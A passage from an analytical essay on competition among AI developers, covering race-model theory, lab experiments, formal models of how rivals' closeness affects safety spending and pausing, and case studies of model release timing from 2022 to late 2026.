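Players' investments ranked by position as the theory predicts, but the amounts differed. In theory, a player two or more points behind should invest nothing, and the leader should then invest 1. Followers invested far more than that, even though players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. Leaders also worked faster than they needed to. The averages somewhat overstate the departure from theory, because they include some rounds with a gap of only one point, where the theory allows followers to sprint. The differences between positions mostly grew in the second half of each session, so followers may learn to give up with practice. If so, experienced companies might follow the theory more closely than these players did.

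Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which they gained a free point from their rival's work, and that the increase was largest for followers. This suggests that shared knowledge keeps a weaker rival in the race. But players gained the free point only when both had invested, so the pattern may arise partly because people who invest in one round tend to invest in the next.

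Other experiments give mixed results. Kassab and Xie describe one from 2018, by Aghion and co-authors, in which tougher competition led players who were level to invest more and those who were behind to invest less, as the inverted-U theory predicts. In another, a 2010 experiment on races with no fixed end and several prizes, Breitmoser and co-authors found that people responded less to changes in the rules than the standard theory implies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, trailing players favoured the unsafe option, which was also the faster one. But that experiment could not show trailing players giving up, because players had only two options and both moved them forward.

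Overall, the experiments support the claim that close rivals push each other hardest, but they give much less support to the idea that a leader can ignore a follower a couple of steps behind.

### Which assumptions fit AI development

**Only a few companies overtake one another for the lead.** Google quickly returned to the top in autumn 2026, and a leader facing a rival like that would be unwise to relax. Because companies deploy models some time after developing them, each also sees the others' progress late, so a follower can catch up unseen. But no company outside the leading three has taken the lead since GPT-4.

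The Lee and Wilde effect is weaker when the loser can compete again. The loser of a patent race gets nothing, but an AI company that misses one level of capability can still compete for the next, and recent leads have been brief. If losing the race in the worked example leaves the leader with a position worth 50 instead of nothing, its success rate is 0.234 against the weak rival and 0.239 against the strong one, barely above the 0.232 it would choose alone.

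The break-even figure is 53.7, the value of the race to a leader with no rival. If losing leaves the leader with that much, a rival of any strength has no effect on its effort. If losing leaves it with more, the leader slows down, because it does well when somebody else makes the discovery. A leader would put the value of losing much lower if it expected the next level to bring a lasting advantage, for example because better AI speeds up its own research. The original result would then hold again.

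Followers copy advances within months. This pushes the leader to work faster by keeping followers close enough to threaten it, but it also weakens the leader's incentive by shortening the time in which it can profit from being first, which reduces the prize, V. In the worked example, if the weak rival's copying cuts V by more than about 18 percent, the leader works more slowly than it would with no rival. For the strong rival, the threshold is about 38 percent. A follower that copies quickly but rarely invents is therefore the most likely to slow the leader's research.

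AI developers commit money to data centres years ahead, as in Loury's model, and divide their existing chips between uses as they go, which is closer to Lee and Wilde's model. A weak rival speeds up the leader in both models, so the difference matters little here.

**AI companies do more than research.** The firms in patent-race models have no customers to defend, so they can respond to a rival only by changing their research. An AI company can instead cut prices and move chips from research to serving customers, which delayed the next milestone in the first section's example. Because the models leave out this response, they are a better guide to a leader that fears losing its technical position than to one that fears losing sales.

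**Leaders already have strong rivals.** The worked example compares one rival with none, but a follower in the AI industry joins a race already under way. If the leader already faces one strong rival, adding the weak one raises the leader's success rate from 0.337 to 0.348, or about 3 percent. If the leader faces two strong rivals, which is closer to the situation in late 2026, the increase is under 2 percent. The same weak rival would raise the rate by 15 percent if it were the only one.

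Even the weak rival in the table, which would beat the leader about 16 percent of the time, may be stronger than most followers. If each of the twenty changes of lead since GPT-4 had been an independent draw, and the followers had together had more than a 14 percent chance each time, they would have had a less than 5 percent chance of never taking the lead. The draws were not independent, so this is only a rough check. Leaders also act on what they believe about a follower's chances, so an unexpectedly good release could make them work faster even if the company behind it was never likely to overtake them.

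## How a rival's closeness affects safety work and willingness to slow down

The worst outcome for a firm in a patent race is losing, but a careless project in a race to build powerful AI could also cause a disaster that harms every developer, including the winner. A leader with a close follower may skip safety work as well as spend more on research, while a leader with a large lead may slow down. Formal models differ on whether a close follower makes restraint harder, and much of the difference comes from their assumptions about what the follower will do next.

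### How a close second lowers the winner's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

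A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by a gap of Δ. The winner's safety level then follows in four steps:

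1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its AI works.
3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s.
4. The leader is secure as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. It wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

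At enmity 0.5, a gap of 0.2 leads the leader to choose a safety level of 0.4. The second team could win only with a safety level below 0.2, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with just under 0.4, which it would prefer to the 0.3 it gets from losing. A gap of 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 20 percent. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the leader takes full precautions and the second team no longer affects its choice.

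The best team always wins here, so a closer second-place team affects only how carefully the winner works. A third-place team has no effect.

The model also has no calendar time. Its scores determine only who finishes first, so the result can't show whether a close follower brings powerful AI sooner. Going beyond the paper, we can roughly treat the scores as months of progress. The leader then has time for safety work equal to the gap in months divided by enmity. At enmity 0.5, a follower four months behind leaves time for eight months of safety work, and one two months behind leaves time for four. If full precautions take at least eight months, the closer follower makes the finish four months earlier. Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months would leave time for 8.8 months of safety work at enmity 0.5 and 4.4 months at enmity 1.

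### More teams, secrecy and luck

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They then compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at enmity 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 3 | Five teams, μ = 3 |
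|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 8% | 17% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 16% | 33% |

When capabilities are public, adding teams always increases danger on average, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. A particular newcomer adds danger only if it ranks in the top two, so a clearly weaker one leaves the leader's safety unchanged.

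When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts corners because it can't tell whether its rivals are even weaker. Adding teams can then reduce the danger, because a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With these formulas, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. Keeping capabilities secret from rivals lowers the risk at μ = 3 but raises it at μ = 1.

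In this model, the team with the best score always wins, which is a strong assumption for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its *decisiveness* parameter sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 88 percent of the time when it is 20. When decisiveness is low, a small lead barely improves a state's chance of winning, so neither state gains much by cutting safety. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety again approaches Δ/e.

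Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' numerical examples, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness, the degree to which a lead rather than luck determines the winner, is above 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close. AI companies' leads have lasted only weeks, which suggests that a small lead does little to determine who wins now, but companies may expect a lead to matter much more later.

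The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead had helped start an American build-up. But the United States kept building after learning the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the mistake can't explain most of them.

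A loser can also cause harm directly, for example by testing a dangerous system before it drops out. If disaster depends equally on both sides' precautions, each side takes fewer of them, because they slow it just as much but supply only half of the safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, this lowers the safety level by a quarter when neither side knows either side's capabilities and enmity is 0.5, unless precautions would otherwise have been well above what full safety requires.

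### Adding a developer or dividing the industry

Whether another developer makes the race more dangerous also depends on where its resources come from. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they spend less of it on safety and more on speed, so development gets faster and the risk of disaster rises.

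In Gan's model of labs competing for a commercial prize, each new lab brings its own computing power. AI surpasses human scientists after 27.7 months with two labs, 18 months with three, as in the first section's example, and 14.6 months with four or five. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the differences between the cases are results of the model.

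Those figures leave out any danger that each new lab adds of its own. If that danger is included, a lab's incentive to race peaks at three labs and then falls, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five labs.

A company founded by staff who leave a leader is closer to the case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, at least if it also takes investment and chips that would otherwise have gone to the leader. A developer with separate state funding is closer to Gan's case. Both results concern the number of developers, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a developer that is well behind.

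The models also differ on whether one firm's caution leads others to slow down. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the AGI paper concludes that rivals should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to more safety work. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can either slow rivals down or speed them up. It improves their odds of winning, which gives them more to lose in a disaster, but it may also make each extra month of lead more valuable to them. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three equal labs, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab has without it, and otherwise they speed up. With four labs, that threshold rises to eight times.

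More safety work doesn't always slow progress either. When Gan makes every lab raise its safety share from 5 percent of its computing power to 25 percent, the labs feel able to race harder. They raise their research share from 50 percent to 75 percent by taking computing power from customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 54 percent, but capability advances faster.

### What players did in a simulated race

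In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 172 pairs of players repeatedly chose between a safe move, which took them forward one step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Each unsafe move raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end. For players who always chose the unsafe move, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

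Players chose unsafe moves about equally often at a maximum risk of 60 percent and of 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that players facing a higher maximum risk would choose safe moves more often. The data also did not support their hypothesis that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

The other findings are exploratory and better treated as ideas to test again. The clearest is that players copied each other. In the two fullest statistical models, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one (p = 0.001 and 0.002).

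The evidence about falling behind is weaker. In the model that accounts for a player's first move, being one step further ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (p = 0.048). In the model that leaves out the first move, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). These estimates apply when both players had just moved safely. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the combined estimates suggest that being further ahead made another unsafe move slightly more likely. The paper's title therefore overstates the findings.

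In this game, a setback hit only the player who had taken the risks. A careless rival could hurt other players only by beating them, and players couldn't protect anyone else by holding back. The experiment is therefore better evidence about copying and competitive pressure than about how companies would treat a shared danger. If companies copy each other as the players did, a careless follower could lower the leader's standards even from some distance behind.

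### When a leader would rather slow down

The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its safety level once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can each choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed) and change it at any time. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that existing safety knowledge can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. Only when the frontier is above the threshold can a disaster happen. It could then happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a lower rate β.

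The paper concentrates on two patterns of behaviour. In *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. In *pacing*, a follower goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, they advance together at speed g. Pacing therefore slows the frontier itself, which the safety levels in the earlier model could not show.

Which pattern can last depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant risk of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. The two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 when g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1.

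- **Below 0.5**, each firm does better by racing than it would if both paced forever, so permanent pacing breaks down.
- **Between 0.5 and 1**, both patterns can last. The firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone.
- **Above 1**, permanent racing breaks down, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The formulas reflect how much capability a firm gains by racing and how much that capability adds to its profit. A firm that races instead of pacing gains 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If its rival makes the same gain, each unit of capability raises the firm's profit by only α − β. If the rival is racing anyway, the firm's alternative is to fall behind, so each unit is worth the full α.

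In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs. The leader is at the safety threshold, and the follower is 0.1 behind. The leader discounts future profit at a rate of 3, and its current profit is set to 1 per unit of time.

1. If both firms race forever, the leader's future profits are worth 1 / (3 − 2 + 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448.
2. If the leader slows to 0.5, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's own progress and the follower's cancel out during this period, so its profit stays at 1. After discounting, the period is worth 0.1504.
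3. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader does too. The race from that point is worth 0.3448, which discounting multiplies by 0.5488.
4. The total value of slowing is 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396.

Slowing leaves the leader about 1.5 percent worse off than racing, so it races. But if the follower also slowed down after catching up, the final stage would be worth 0.4 instead of 0.3448, and the total would be about 0.370. Slowing would then be about 7 percent better than racing. The two cases have the same gap and danger, and differ only in the follower's later behaviour.

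Repeating the calculation with other leads shows that slowing at once beats racing forever only when the lead is less than about 0.29, even if the follower is certain to pace after catching up. The leader gives up some profit while it waits, and the benefit of joint pacing comes too late if the follower is far behind. In this middle range of risk, a weaker follower can therefore make the leader less willing to slow down, which is the opposite of what the gap-and-enmity rule implies for safety. When risk is above the upper cutoff, waiting is worthwhile in itself, so slowing beats racing forever whatever the lead.

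Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all make restraint more likely in this model. By contrast, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the possible disaster doesn't affect the decision to deploy. Each player in that model expects its rival to deploy if it waits, and a disaster hurts both equally whoever causes it, so waiting forfeits the prize without avoiding the danger.

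The difference is how much danger a leader can avoid by slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows at the threshold keeps everyone safe at least until the follower catches up. That period is very short if the follower is right behind, so Tan's argument fits a race between equals better than one between a leader and a distant follower.

### Hidden progress and trust

Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can't see each other's newest models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows this with a deployment lag, L, and assumes that a new model creates no risk until its release. Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices only after L has passed, when the racing firm already has a lead of L(1 − g). The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead. If pacing firms progress at half speed (g = 0.5), a six-month lag allows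 a lead worth three months of full-speed progress.

When danger is in the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is below a certain limit. With a constant risk of 0.9 above the threshold and the same numbers as before, that limit is about 0.61 units of time, which is long enough to build a hidden lead of about 0.30. Pacing can survive any lag if the danger is above the upper cutoff, but it fails however short the lag is if the danger is below the lower one.

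The paper suggests that outside evaluators such as METR could report on unreleased models, so rivals would learn about them sooner. But a report reassures rivals only if it reveals enough, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of the company's progress.

Fudenberg and Koh found a similar problem in *Racing to Ruin*, which assumes that a firm that stops developing can never restart. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster occurs, even when they would have stopped if they could see each other's actions perfectly. The firm that stops first bears most of the loss, because its technology stops improving while its rival keeps advancing and creating danger.

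They then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, racing to disaster is the only outcome. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. With fast enough monitoring, stopping early becomes stable again.

### How far a rival pushes the frontier

*Racing to Ruin* also gives limits on how advanced the technology gets before the firms stop. The firms all move at the same fixed speed, so these limits describe how far the frontier goes, not how fast. Risk comes only from pushing the frontier further. A firm whose rival has already stopped will continue as long as the percentage increase in its profit from slightly more advanced technology exceeds the added chance of disaster.

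With perfect visibility, the frontier always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and wrongly believed the rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates what it will gain by continuing, so whenever it wants to stop, a better-informed firm does too.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms divide a market according to how far apart their technologies are, and the risk rises steadily as the frontier advances. With the settings they use for one of their charts, the condition for stopping gives these results:

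| Rival's technology when it stopped | Point at which the leader stops |
|---|---|
| 0 (in effect, no rival) | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| Level with the leader | 3.5 |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a weak rival pushes the frontier further than no rival would, and an equal one pushes it further still. This result depends on their assumption that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own next advance. In the example, the gain increases because a leader with a strong rival still has a large part of the market to win. If profits depended on each firm's technology separately, the rival's level would make no difference and the two limits would be the same. If a strong rival discouraged further work, as it does in some patent races, the limits might not hold. The model is therefore useful for working out what follows if stronger rivals make scaling more profitable,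 but it can't show that they do.

### How long a leader can afford to wait

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each either race or pause. When the two are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control of AI would be extremely harmful. When the gap is larger, another outcome becomes possible, which the paper calls "Subversion". The leader pauses because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

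The danger posed by a trailing developer depends on its strength and hostility. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier version of that model a larger gap reduced risk when hostility was low but increased it when hostility was high. A distant follower with little to lose may gamble. The gap-and-enmity rule leaves this out because under that rule the best team always wins.

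The time a leader has before a follower catches up is not simply the gap in months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a follower's progress into its own research and *diffusion*, which is what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

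catch-up time = lead in months × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, and the follower was keeping pace until then. The formula gives these times for a lead of six months and for Kimi K3's 4.4:

| Share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion | Time to close a 6-month lead | Time to close a 4.4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
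| None | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| Half | 8.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Four-fifths | 12.1 months | 8.9 months |

Gan's main example is a country six months behind that would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up over time, these figures imply that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the 81 percent is inferred from that scenario rather than measured. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months because its own research would be much faster.

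For a leader that wants to slow down, the source of a follower's progress can therefore matter as much as the gap. If the follower mostly copies, the leader can slow down a lot without being overtaken, as long as it still advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. In Gan's example, the leader can do this by putting 0.86 percent of its computing power into capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it puts only 0.5 percent into capability research and 25 percent into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

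The leader's room to slow down also shrinks during a pause that both sides observe, because their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it restarted after a year and 5.7 months after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a breach would therefore give the leader enough warning if the follower restarted at the beginning of the pause. If the follower restarted a year later, it would overtake the leader before the system detected the breach.

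## Whether weaker developers bring release dates forward

A company's release dates are public, while its research effort is mostly hidden from outsiders. Release dates are therefore the obvious place to look for signs that weaker developers make leaders hurry, though two dates alone can't show that one launch caused another.

### A test for whether one release hastened another

Suppose a follower releases a model and a leader releases one two weeks later. Four checks help to separate a reaction from a coincidence.

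1. **Date both releases in the same way.** Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but at first gave access only to selected security specialists. Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced general access on 13 October. A rival model launched in between came either before or after Argon, depending on which date one uses.
2. **Find out when the second model was ready.** Early testers, use by the company's own staff and the model's knowledge cutoff all give clues. If the developer had already finished training, the first release could affect only the final testing, the price and the launch date.
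3. **Look for a change of plan.** The best evidence is a planned date that somebody recorded before the first release. Later statements are weaker, because a company may want to seem unworried, or may want to seem ready for a fight.
4. **Compare with the usual interval.** If the second model arrived about when the developer's past habits would predict, there is nothing left for the first release to explain.

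The fourth check rules out some releases that look like responses to a competitor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the same month Google released Gemini 3, but it was already releasing a new Opus every three months. *Think Fast* (2026) lists Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Coincidental timing has become more likely since then. By Mark Sullivan's count, Anthropic released a flagship every 26 days in the second half of 2026 and OpenAI every 51 days. If both kept to a regular schedule regardless of competitors, and a follower launched a model on a random day, Anthropic would have a 54 percent chance of releasing a flagship within the next two weeks and OpenAI a 27 percent chance. At least one of them would appear to be responding about two times in three. If smaller models also count, a release within two weeks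 is nearly certain. NDTV counts at least 10 to 12 launches and updates by the big American companies in September 2026 alone.

A company can also react to a rival's launch before it happens. OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of technical problems, server capacity, or rivals' announcements and leaks, according to reporting by The Verge that TechYes reproduces. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) points out that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both came out in the few days before Google announced Argon. Any of the three companies might have been trying to pre-empt another, and the order of the launches can't show which.

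### ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3

In three well-known cases, a company raised the alarm or promised to hurry after a rival's release. The last column of the table compares the developer that released first with the one that responded.

| First release | Apparent response | Days between | Position of the first developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google announces Bard, 6 February 2023 | 68 | About level in capability, ahead in products |
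| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 11 | Behind in capability and products, ahead on price |
| Google's Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 23 | Ahead on several benchmarks, behind in users |

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest example of a developer changing its plans. According to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*, Google's leaders said that the company had similar capabilities to ChatGPT but that moving too quickly would be a major "reputational risk". In January 2023 Google told employees to speed up work on a competitor. Latin Times dates Google's internal "code red" to less than a month after ChatGPT's launch, and quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai's post announcing Bard. The chatbot ran on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had first shown in 2021.

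ChatGPT almost certainly brought Bard's release forward, but Google already had the underlying technology. Nobody can say whether Bard came months or years early, because Google had no earlier chatbot of this kind on general release and so no usual interval between releases to compare against. OpenAI was also not a weaker developer in the sense that matters here. It was a far smaller company, but by Google's own account its technology was at best equal to Google's and its product was ahead.

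**OpenAI and DeepSeek R1.** DeepSeek was about a month behind on the ECI and probably further behind in practical use. Even so, R1 prompted OpenAI to change its plans publicly. On 27 January 2025, Altman called R1 impressive for its price, promised that OpenAI would deliver "much better models" and added, "we will pull up some releases", The Hill reported.

Altman didn't say which releases he meant. BGR guessed in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. The smaller o3-mini came out four days after his post. But on 17 January, three days before DeepSeek released R1, Altman had written that OpenAI had a final version of o3-mini and planned to ship it in about two weeks. OpenAI may have brought other products forward, but o3-mini, the most obvious candidate, shipped on the schedule he had given before R1. Windows Central also reported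 that Altman intended to continue with OpenAI's existing research roadmap, so his promise concerned release dates and not the next round of research.

**OpenAI and Gemini 3.** Altman declared a "code red" in a memo at the start of December 2025, which Goldman (2025) compared with Google's three years earlier. The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to the 9th (Sun, 2025), though it came out on the 11th. Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for releasing the model that week. She said OpenAI had been building it "for many months". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that outside customers had tested the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the memo.

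These accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could have launched a nearly finished model a little sooner than planned. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* mentions that some employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model, which also suggests a hurried launch. So does the short interval after GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released on 12 November. At OpenAI's average interval of 46 days in the first half of 2026, GPT-5.2 would have come out on 28 December rather than 11 December. If The Verge's sources were right that OpenAI had always planned a December release, Gemini 3 brought it forward by 20 days at most.

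Google was behind only in users. *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's best models on several benchmarks, while the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users against a reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. OpenAI was defending its customers from a rival with a better model. A follower with a worse model might have alarmed it less.

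### August 2026, when the leaders did not answer

People remember these three episodes because a response followed, which makes them a biased sample. A fairer test would start from followers' releases and check whether the leaders responded. August 2026 comes close to providing such a test.

On 19 August the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the race as more or less paused at the very front. Epoch AI's scores support this for public models. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, still had the top score on 1 September. It had then led for 12 weeks, compared with a median of about seven weeks for leading models since early 2024.

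Developers behind the frontier had not paused their releases. In Epoch AI's September data, the best models from Alibaba, Meta, SpaceXAI, Google and DeepSeek had all come out between 2 and 13 August. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) confirms that Gemini 3.7 Flash came out three weeks after 3.6 Flash, at an introductory price half its predecessor's original price.

OpenAI slowed down in the middle of this run. On 7 August it disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. It said it was stopping internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). On 18 August it described a two-week pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development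 over safety, and that its policy had committed it to do so once a model reached this level of risk.

OpenAI stopped work on its next flagship in August despite the launch of five models by less capable developers, which suggests that leaders do not automatically respond to followers' launches. These models were roughly five or six months behind the frontier when they came out, so a two-week delay would not have let any of them overtake OpenAI. Anthropic was a closer threat because its best public model was level with OpenAI's or slightly better, but Siegler notes that Anthropic had also been holding models back.

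Siegler mentions other possible reasons for the lull: the labs may have wanted to limit their spending before selling shares to the public, or may have run short of computing power. Releases also slowed more than research did. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason for needing better safeguards. The followers' launches could also have shortened the pause without preventing it. Altman said on 7 August that he hoped the delay would not be "too long", though he did not mention rivals as a reason for haste. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that by 1 September OpenAI was preparing to release Astra with restricted access to its advanced hacking features.

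August therefore counts against the idea that any good release from a follower makes the leaders bring forward their next flagship. But it is only one month, and it came just after security incidents that gave the leaders an unusually strong reason to wait.

Weaker developers may have had more influence over the release of cheaper models. Google introduced three in July, and Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) linked them to a surge in the use of open models, which can cost less. Google also had its own reasons to release them. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, points out that demand for Google's models was growing while computing power was scarce, and that improving smaller models takes less computing power.

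Competitive pressure can lead a company to release a finished model sooner, but the company can't release a model it has failed to build. Pichai had promised Google's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, and it had still not appeared in early September, when Google's best model was tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta had just overtaken Google, and its Alexandr Wang posted "gemini who?". Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded several candidates because they didn't improve enough on the Flash models.

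### Google's four models in seven weeks

Google then announced four Gemini 4 models between 30 September and 18 November. The scores below are from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Announced | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | New flagship | 50 |
| Carbon | 28 October | Flagship for the longest and hardest tasks | 59 |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | Fast everyday model, replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54 |
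| Neon | 18 November | Mid-priced model, replacing Argon | 61 |

Argon's score is from its "high" setting, while Hydrogen's and Neon's are from a setting one step higher. Hydrogen scored 51 at "high", according to Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Hydrogen」公開 3.8 Flashの後継、タスクを2.5倍速く完了* (2026).

Google was already releasing models frequently before the autumn, with five Gemini models in the 43 days from 21 July to 2 September. In July it had also committed to monthly releases, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. The difference in the autumn was that some of the models were large.

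*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) offers a better measure than counting launches. It counts only the dates on which a developer's best score on a benchmark rose, and it leaves out benchmarks that leading models have nearly solved or to which people submit many variants of the same model. This method excludes Hydrogen, because Carbon had already scored higher. A measure of the whole industry's pace would count only the dates on which the highest score from any developer rose. Of the four models, only Carbon clearly raised that score on the Artificial Analysis index. Neon scored higher than Carbon but ranked third, because Anthropic and OpenAI had released better models in the meantime.

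The Claude and GPT models released in the few days before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon can't have prompted Google to build it, though they could have affected the day of the announcement. Mynavi News' *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026) reported that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when it was announced. Pichai had said in July that Google was already training Gemini 4, and 9to5Google (2026) expected it in November or December based on past releases. Argon came a month or two before that forecast. But it was Google's first new top model since Gemini 3.5 Pro failed to appear in June, so it could also reasonably be considered three months late.

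Pichai presented Carbon as part of a plan too. "I did say we'd be releasing our models periodically", he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model*. He would probably have said the same if Google had rushed the release. But the July commitment came before any of the launches that Carbon might have been a response to.

Google trailed for most of this period and was under pressure from the companies ahead of it. Evidence that a weaker developer can speed up stronger ones would be a case where Anthropic or OpenAI hurried a release because of Google. The best candidate is Claude Fable 5.2, which came out 12 days after Google announced Carbon, but Anthropic had probably begun training it in the summer.

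### What an earlier release does to development

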